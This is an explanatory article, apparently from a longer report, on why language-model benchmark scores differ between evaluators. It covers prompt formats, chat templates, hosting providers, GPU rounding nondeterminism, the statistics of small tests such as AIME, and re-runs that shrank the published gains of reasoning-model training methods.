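According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, there are now more than two dozen harnesses, and scores on nominally the same test can differ by up to 20 points. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database that includes both of LLaMA-65B's scores and the harness used for each.

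### Few-shot examples and chat templates

A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a bare exam question with another exam question. Solved examples placed before the question, known as few-shot examples, show the model that it should answer with a letter. MMLU comes with five fixed examples per subject. For most other tests, evaluators choose their own examples, and the number varies. On HellaSwag, Hugging Face's leaderboard used ten and HELM used none.

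An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests. In that training, the developer puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking and where the model's reply begins. A chat template is the rule for adding these markers to a prompt.

Prompt templates differ between models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the ones it used. The prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts with a system message, a general instruction that comes before the user's message. It tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The prompt for two small DeepSeek reasoning models has no system message and ends with a tag that opens the chain of thought.

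Without the chat template, an instruction-tuned model gets text in a form it rarely saw in its later training, while a base model given the template gets markers that may mean nothing to it. An evaluator comparing the two kinds of model must therefore choose between giving both the same text and giving each a suitable prompt. With a chat model, the evaluator also has to decide whether to put the solved examples in one long message or in earlier turns of the conversation.

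A template can also change the prompt without the evaluator noticing. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight uses two different prompts. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the date change alone could cause up to 37.6% of outputs to differ between computers that would otherwise have produced identical text. They fixed the date for all their experiments.

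### OLMES, a standard for base models

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, tried to settle these choices for ten multiple-choice tests. They first collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B scored between 48.8% and 67.6% across five sources. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, although both sources described the test as ARC-Challenge with 25 examples. The two models were about equal on the leaderboard, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but 11 points apart in Meta's figures.

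The main reason was the question format. Meta showed the options and had the model choose a letter. The leaderboard used the cloze format, which leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question.

Neither the letter format nor the cloze format suits every model. Of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight scored close to chance in the letter format but did better in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% in the letter format and 69.0% in the cloze format. Models apparently learn to use the letter format during training. One version of OLMo-7B, an open model, scored at chance level on MMLU in the letter format until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already above chance.

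OLMES therefore tests every model in both formats and keeps the higher score. It also fixes the prompt wording and supplies five examples per test, which the team chose by hand so that the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

For the cloze format, it specifies how to correct the probabilities on each test. On ARC-Challenge and two other tests, the evaluator divides an option's probability after the question by its probability without the question. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0001 without it, while "bathtub" has 0.01 and 0.005. Before the correction, "bathtub" scores higher because it is the more common word. But the question makes "whirlpool bath" 20 times as likely and "bathtub" only twice as likely, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher after the correction.

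Anyone who follows these rules can compare a new model directly with earlier OLMES results. But because OLMES keeps the higher score, two models' scores may come from different question formats. In OLMES, Llama 2 7B scores 54.2% on ARC-Challenge with the cloze format, while Llama 2 13B scores 67.3% with the letter format. Some of that 13-point gap may reflect the larger model's skill with the letter format, not its knowledge of science.

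The 2024 standard also leaves out chat models, chains of thought and answer extraction, so it doesn't cover the way evaluators test reasoning models. Stanford CRFM tried a simpler remedy for MMLU that year. It reran the major models with the same prompts and the same five examples per subject, but had to prompt Claude differently (*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024).

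### Four prompts for GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a reasoning benchmark gets, but the four harnesses that Epoch AI compared all present it differently.

| Harness | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | none | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | think step by step, then give the letter on the last line after "Answer:" | depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
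| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | question first, then a request for the final letter | none | 1 |
| openbench (Groq) | give the letter on the last line after "Answer:" | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the 198 questions. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with the same settings. The test can't rule out that prompts or temperature have an effect of two or three points, but an effect as large as the LLaMA gap would have been obvious.

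Epoch AI also compared its results with the scores developers had published for eight models and found no significant difference for any of them.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
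| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The figure for Mistral Large comes from an outside tester, because Mistral didn't publish one. Six of the other seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. Developers may therefore have a slight advantage. This comparison could easily miss it, because a single model's gap would have to be about four to six points to be detected. None of these models' scores is mainly the result of a well-chosen prompt.

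In October 2024 Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Prompts seem to matter less for newer reasoning models, probably because these models write out their working whatever the prompt says, whereas an older model may answer at once unless the prompt asks for steps.

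Prompts still matter in some settings. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points across four benchmarks, including MMLU and MatSciBench, and that the direction of the effect depended on the type of task. Epoch AI limits its conclusion to reasoning models on simple tests. When a model works as an agent, the prompt is part of the scaffold, which can change scores far more.

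### The company that runs the model

Few evaluators run large models on their own computers. Most send the questions to a provider, a company that hosts the model. The developer is often the only provider of a closed model, but any company can host an open one. Epoch AI found that for open models, the choice of provider affected GPQA Diamond scores much more than the prompt did.

Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times, and counted the answer as wrong if the request still failed. GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, scored about 80% through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

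The low scores had several causes. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished responses, or cut responses off at a lower token limit than they advertised. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens, so Epoch AI dropped the providers that allow less. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. As a result, gpt-oss performed the same there at low, medium and high effort.

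Counting failed requests as wrong answers makes a score partly a measure of the provider's reliability. If a model would get 80% of the questions right but half of the requests fail, its score is 40%. Epoch AI counted failures this way only to compare providers. For its published model results, it normally repeats failed requests until no errors remain.

The format of the evaluator's requests can also affect scores. Most providers accept a standard format that OpenAI introduced, but this format may not support all of a model's features. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between the standard format and its own.

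Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and providers, found similar differences on AIME 2025 when it ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort 32 times with each provider. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six providers scored 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems, while Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

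A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure scored 93.3% as well. Anyone who tested the model on Azure at high effort before the fix would have published a medium-effort score labeled "high".

CompactifAI's result probably has a different cause, because the company sells heavily compressed models. Quantization, a common compression method, stores each parameter with fewer bits. This saves memory and makes the model faster but makes its calculations less exact. Providers often don't say how much they have compressed a model, and Willison points out that even knowing this wouldn't be enough to predict the model's score.

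Providers still differed in accuracy in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the accuracy of 15 providers as a percentage of a reference version's, on a mix of tool use, hard questions and long documents. Ten were within four percent of the reference, but Together reached only 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Amazon, near the bottom of the AIME list a year earlier, had the highest figure, 104%. DeepInfra had 98%, but it failed to complete 31.6% of requests in Artificial Analysis' speed and reliability tests. An evaluator who counted those failures as wrong answers would get a much lower score.

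An evaluator can check a provider by running a test on which the model's score is already known. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* describes using the benchmark this way, since a large gap between two providers of the same model suggests a fault at one of them. The developer's own service is the natural reference, but evaluators with private questions may not want to send them there. Readers of published scores can seldom make this check, because only 2% of the results that IBM Research and its partners collected name the serving platform. Fewer than a quarter give settings such as temperature.

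### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Even at temperature 0, a model often produces different text from the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

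A language model adds up thousands of numbers at each step, and adding them in a different order slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. Usually one token is far more likely than the others, so the model's choice stays the same. But in an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two runs chose different words, after which the texts can increasingly differ. Reasoning models are especially affected because they write so much and often have two nearly tied candidates.

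The order of additions changes because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model split long sums into parts. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that batch size is the main reason why hosted models' outputs vary. The order of the calculations is fixed for a given batch but changes with the size of the batch. A common explanation, which the lab illustrates with a passage from Yuan and colleagues, is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, the result was identical every time.

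The lab then asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The lab fixed this by making the GPU add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. Processing is slower with the fix because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix and 55 with it, which the lab reduced to 42 by improving part of the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, another program for serving models, with an average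 slowdown of about 34%. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and for work that others need to reproduce.

### How much rounding moves a score

Yuan and colleagues measured how rounding affects benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 conditions, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. They repeated this with three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both take 16 bits. BF16, the usual choice, keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1. FP16 keeps slightly more, and FP32, which takes 32 bits, keeps about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 conditions, in percentage points.

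| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

For the DeepSeek reasoning model, 9.15 points on AIME is nearly three of the 30 problems. Its response to the same AIME problem also typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. On MATH-500, more than 90% of its responses differed between conditions in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its score there changed by only about a point, because many of the differing responses reach the same answer and the remaining changes partly cancel out over 500 problems.

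FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of responses differed between conditions.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix still gives different results on different types of GPU, and LayerCast makes the rounding differences much smaller without removing them. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU and found that, with ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of them, depending on the model and benchmark. LayerCast cut this to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues' own method keeps the order of additions the same on every type of GPU for most of the computation. With this method, only one problem across 12 combinations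 of model and benchmark still produced different text, and the method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

Identical output lets others check a result exactly, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability. If a model solves an AIME problem with one order of additions and fails with another, fixing the order only decides which of the two results the evaluator sees. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough computing power run the test many times at a temperature above 0 and report the average with error bars. With 16 runs of AIME 2024 in BF16, the DeepSeek model's average still varied by 1.7 points between hardware conditions. With 64 runs, the variation fell to 0.4 points, and FP32 was no more stable.

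## Chance variation on small tests

Averaging 64 runs makes a model's AIME score almost repeatable, but only on the same 30 problems. The score would probably have been different on 30 other problems of the same kind. Chance therefore affects a score through both the choice of problems and what the model happens to write in a particular run.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the items as a random sample from a large, imaginary pool of similar items. For any model, each item has a true success rate, the share of correct answers the model would give over endless attempts. If a test has *n* items and the model takes it *K* times, the variance of its average score is

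(variance between items + average variance within an item / *K*) / *n*.

The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. The variance between items is large if the model succeeds much more often on some items than on others. The variance within an item is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the model's success rate on that item, so it peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

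Repeating a test on the same problems reduces only the within-item variance, because it averages out random variation in the model's results on each problem. Suppose a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance within an item is 1/6. On 30 items, the standard error is 9.1 points with one run, 6.5 with four and 5.4 with 64, and more runs cannot bring it below 5.3. Now suppose the model always solves the same 15 problems and always fails the other 15. Every run gives exactly 50%, but the standard error stays at 9.1 points regardless of the number of runs.

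Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose a model's success rates on the items of a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model would always be right on half the items and always wrong on the rest. This removes the variance within items but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce the variance between items.

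### What gap each test can detect

With a single run, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's score as a fraction, so the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. When two models have similar scores, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.4 times that of either score, because both scores contain chance error. A gap is usually called significant if there is less than a 5% chance that two equally good models would differ by at least as much, which means a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors.

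| Test | Items | Typical score | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant gap | True gap the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | 25 points | 36 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 80% | 2.8 points | 7.9 points | 11.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | 1.3 points | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |

The values in the last column are higher because chance can also hide a real difference. If one model were truly 7.9 points better on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, the measured gap would be less than 7.9 points about half the time.

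A gap on AIME must be about eight problems out of 30 to be significant at this level. In the dispute over the Grok 3 chart, o3-mini led Grok 3 by 9.3 points on single attempts at AIME 2025. The single-run formula gives that gap a standard error of 9.9 points, so the lead is weak evidence about which model was better at such problems.

The uncertainty stays large even when a team averages several runs. *STEPS* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, calculates 95% intervals for Qwen3-8B by repeatedly drawing problems at random from each test. The interval on MATH-500 ran only from 95.5% to 98.0%. On AIME 2025, the model averaged 67.5%, with an interval from 54.2% to 80.4%, so the paper does not treat any single difference in AIME scores as significant.

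The usual standard error formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives o3's 100% on AIME 2025 by majority vote a standard error of zero, which would mean that the system could never miss a similar problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One of them, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 88.6% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations.

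### Comparing two models item by item

When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can reduce the error by comparing them item by item. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 items and model B solves 72. If the evaluator treats the scores as results from two separate tests, the eight-point difference has a standard error of 6.0 points and is not significant. But the same totals can come from very different sets of answers.

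| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve the item | 71 | 58 |
| Only A solves it | 9 | 22 |
| Only B solves it | 1 | 14 |
| Neither solves it | 19 | 6 |
| Standard error of the eight-point gap | 3.1 points | 5.9 points |

When two models, A and B, take the same test, only the items that one solves and the other misses are evidence of which is better. If *a* is the share of items that only A solves, *b* the share that only B solves, and *n* the number of items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √[(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*]. Suppose A solves eight more items than B. If the models are similar, they might disagree on only ten items, with A solving nine of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so A's lead is significant. If the models are dissimilar, they might disagree on 36 items,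 with A solving 22. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time.

A reader who finds 80% in one paper and 72% in another can't tell which column applies and has to assume the larger error. Item-by-item results would solve this problem, and some benchmarks publish them. For instance, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used public lists of which SWE-bench Verified tasks each of 129 systems had solved. Such lists allow paired comparisons across papers, but they don't remove differences in prompts, scaffolds or token limits.

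Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a model that scores around 50% needs a lead of about 11 points to be significantly ahead in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing the items or averaging many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The combination works so well because the same items tend to be hard for different models. Pairing cancels most of that shared difficulty, and averaging reduces the random variation that remains.

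Wang found that, across many benchmarks, when two models are each run once and compared question by question, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly that of a single score. By this rule, the smallest statistically significant gap would be about 18 points on AIME, 5.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 on MATH-500. Averaging many runs per model could more than halve the figure for MATH-500, where run-to-run variation typically causes most of the error in such comparisons.

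Miller works through a similar case for a test with 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond. He calculates that a paired comparison with one run per model would detect a true gap of 13.2 points 80% of the time, and that ten runs per model would lower that gap to 7.5 points. Through an arithmetic slip, he cuts the variance between items by only a third, when pairing would halve it given the correlation of 0.5 he assumes between the two models' success rates. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same slip affects his estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. Under his assumptions, about 730 would be enough.

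A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equally good. *VeriContest* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found no significant difference on a proof-writing task with 1,006 problems.

### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that each item is drawn independently. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, breaks this assumption because it repeats the same 250 school problems in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a problem in English will often misunderstand it in French too, so the 2,500 items provide much less information than 2,500 different problems would.

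Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group are correlated. In his data from Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Chance can affect scores even more on tests made from templates. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and repeatedly drew 100 problems from the set. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the score for the whole set only 51% of the time.

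Grouping by software project matters less on SWE-bench Verified. In draws of 40 tasks, scores varied by 7.1 points when the tasks came from the whole benchmark and by 9.0 points when they came from only two projects. For a typical system, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results, so results within one project varied nearly as much as results across several.

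### Is a contest a sample of anything?

The AIME problems are not a random sample from a larger pool. One could argue that only a model's score on the 30 problems in AIME 2025 matters, so the error from choosing problems is irrelevant. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also point out in *MathArena* that people are often ranked by small contests, which suggests that small contests can be reliable.

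NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses two measures of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

If only the 30 AIME problems matter, the variance between items does not count toward the standard error. In the example with evenly spread success rates, 64 runs leave a standard error of 0.9 points, so a three-point gap between two such models would be significant. An evaluator could then correctly say that one model does better on AIME 2025 under the conditions of the test. This approach is also right if the problems matter in themselves. As Wang notes, nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model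 solved an important open problem.

A claim that one model is better at competition mathematics, or that a training method improves reasoning, is about problems outside the test, so the error estimate has to include the error from choosing which problems to test. For example, Balunovic and colleagues found that, with four attempts per problem, GLM 4.5 led Grok 4 by 2.5 points on AIME 2025 but trailed it by 11.8 points on CMIMC, a university-run contest with 40 problems.

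Balunovic and colleagues reply that model rankings on AIME, CMIMC and a third contest, HMMT, have correlations above 0.8. This is good evidence that one contest can separate strong models from weak ones, but it does little to establish the order of the top models. In their own paired tests, GPT-5 could rank anywhere from first to fourth on average, and Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast could each rank from first to fifth.

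The error from choosing items is approximate because it assumes a pool of similar problems that doesn't exist. Contest authors deliberately mix easy and hard problems, which may make scores steadier than random draws would. Evaluators can avoid much of the argument by reporting both this error and the run-to-run error. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark with 100 programming tasks and five runs per model, bases its main intervals on the variation between tasks, reports run-to-run intervals separately and uses paired tests to rank models.

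### When a table compares many models

The more models a table contains, the more likely it is that some gap looks significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one falsely significant gap among their six pairs 19% of the time. It then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in ordinary paired tests, but only three did under a stricter threshold that allowed for the number of comparisons.

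A lead can also be too large to be chance and still depend on a few parts of a test. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined this on ten public leaderboards, each of which averages results over several tasks, datasets or subjects. He compared up to 20 leading models on each, 1,702 pairs in all, and called a lead fragile if it failed any of three checks:

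- The average gap is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks.
- The leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

By this standard, 52% of the leads were fragile, meaning they failed at least one check. The share was lower on the two language-model leaderboards, at 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, but reached 75% on one for time-series forecasting.

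These checks measure whether a lead is consistent across tasks, not whether it could be due to chance. On MMLU, 142 of the 190 pairs differed significantly in a paired test across its 57 subjects, but only 115 leads passed all three checks. At least 27 leads were therefore both significant and fragile. The share of fragile leads was about the same whether Oh used seven subjects or all 57. It was highest among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim the best result.

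## What happened when published comparisons were run again

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, together with smaller models that anyone could download and train further. Many papers soon claimed that a new training method had made a small model much better at mathematics. Most used one of two approaches. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

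In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran published models to check comparisons of methods based on scores from different papers. They first collected the test conditions behind the AIME 2024 scores of 21 open models. Eleven models had run at temperature 0.6, five at 0, three at 0.7 and one at 0.4. Most could write up to 32,768 tokens, but three could write only about 3,000. Seven scores were averages of 64 runs, and three came from a single run. The teams had used at least seven harnesses, and some had written their own. For one model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found no temperature, length limit or number of runs.

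### How far one setting moves a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a school contest with 40 problems, changing one setting at a time. One setting was the seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens, so a new seed gives a new run. Another was top-p, which limits that choice. At 0.9, the model picks only among the most probable tokens that together have a 90% probability.

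| Setting | What the team tried | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 runs per model | up to 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | up to 8 points |
| Hardware | five computer clusters | up to 8 points on AIME |
| Harness | lighteval and evalchemy | none for one model, 4.5 points for another |
| Output limit | a range of limits | lower limits cost points, more for some models than others |
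| Prompt | with and without a mathematics instruction and chat template | fine-tuned models did worst with neither |

The paper gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, but with 30 independent problems it can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15 must be the gap between the best and worst runs. Gaps of that size are common. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, 64 times on AIME 2024. Its scores ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%. On AIME 2025 it scored 16.7% in the first run and 36.7% in the second.

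The hardware effect is probably smaller than it looks. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as was the team's usual practice on AIME, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by four to five points by chance. The 4.5-point gap between harnesses is based on three runs with each harness and could also be due to chance.

The output limit can distort even a comparison between a model and its own starting point. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports median response lengths on AIME 2024 of 16,363 tokens for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. A limit of 16,000 tokens would therefore cut off more than half of the starting model's responses and fewer than half of DeepScaleR's, and some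 of DeepScaleR's lead would come from its shorter responses.

Sun and colleagues looked at settings that papers seldom mention. They tested DeepSeek's small models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and averaged 64 runs for each score. When they repeated a test with nothing changed, the average moved by at most 1.4 points.

Online copies of the AIME problems differ in how they describe the diagrams. Switching copies moved scores by up to 3.9 points, and models usually did better with complete descriptions. Putting the instructions before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than two points, as did splitting a model across two GPUs.

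The order of the answer options mattered more. On GPQA Diamond, changing the order or moving the correct answer usually shifted scores by more than five points. Models did best when the correct answer was always option A, which is the default in some harnesses. With this arrangement, DeepSeek's four models, from smallest to largest, scored 40.3%, 54.7%, 61.3% and 67.4%, compared with the 33.8%, 49.1%, 59.1% and 62.1% that DeepSeek had reported. A team that tested its own model in such a harness and compared it with DeepSeek's reported figures could show a gain of two to six points even if its model was no better.

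Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Sun and colleagues calculate that estimating a model's long-run score to within one point, with 90% confidence, takes 69 to 116 runs on AIME and 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond. Each run also needs a different seed, because a model tends to write the same text again when the seed is fixed. An average of 16 runs with the same seed may therefore tell us little more than one run.

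### Which gains survived

For their main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used one harness and the same type of rented computer to run all the models on six mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They averaged ten runs on the first three and three runs on the others. They used the right chat template for each model and the temperature and top-p that suited it best. The limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models based on Qwen2.5-Math, which can't handle long texts.

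Tu and colleagues later did a similar re-run with 32 attempts per problem, which took about 3,500 hours of GPU time. The table compares both re-runs with the published AIME 2024 scores of three models. All three were made by training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
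| DeepSeek's starting model | 28.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3's published lead of almost 18 points over the starting model disappeared in both re-runs. DeepScaleR still led by seven to eight points, a little over half the lead implied by the published figures.

Neither team established why Open-RS3's published score was so high. Hochlehnert and colleagues list that score as an average of 32 runs. Such an average varies by only about a point, so if that is correct, luck can't explain the gap. A single lucky run could come much closer to the published score, since the starting model reached 43.3% in Sun and colleagues' best runs.

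In the first re-run, most other reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's small models also did little to raise scores. Light-R1, with 7 billion parameters, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for its starting model. The two L1 models did no better than their starting models, but their developers had trained them mainly to write less. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly.

Hochlehnert and colleagues were sometimes too strict. They argue that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's own runs, but that range describes single runs, and an average of ten runs is much more precise. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points in their data is 2.6 times its standard error from run-to-run variation, which would normally count as significant. Their verdict on STILL-3 was probably right anyway, because the lead shrank to 0.3 points in the larger re-run. Their verdict on FastCuRL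 is less clear. They say its gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but it gained 4.7 points there, a little over twice the standard error. It also scored slightly higher on AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench than DeepScaleR, the only model in this group whose improvement they call robust.

Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on models without earlier reasoning training. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 29.0% to 43.8% on OlympiadBench. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9% and 41.3%, so Oat-Zero roughly matched a model that was already available. Open Reasoner Zero beat Qwen's instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on five of the six tests, with 83.9% against 77.1% on MATH-500, and lost only on Minerva Math. The paper says that it won on all six, but its own table contradicts this.

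### How the gains fell on AIME 2025

A training method that improves mathematical reasoning should also help on a newer math contest. The table shows how many points seven models gained over their starting models when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran the comparisons.

| Model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
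| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | reinforcement learning | +16.4 | +15.7 |
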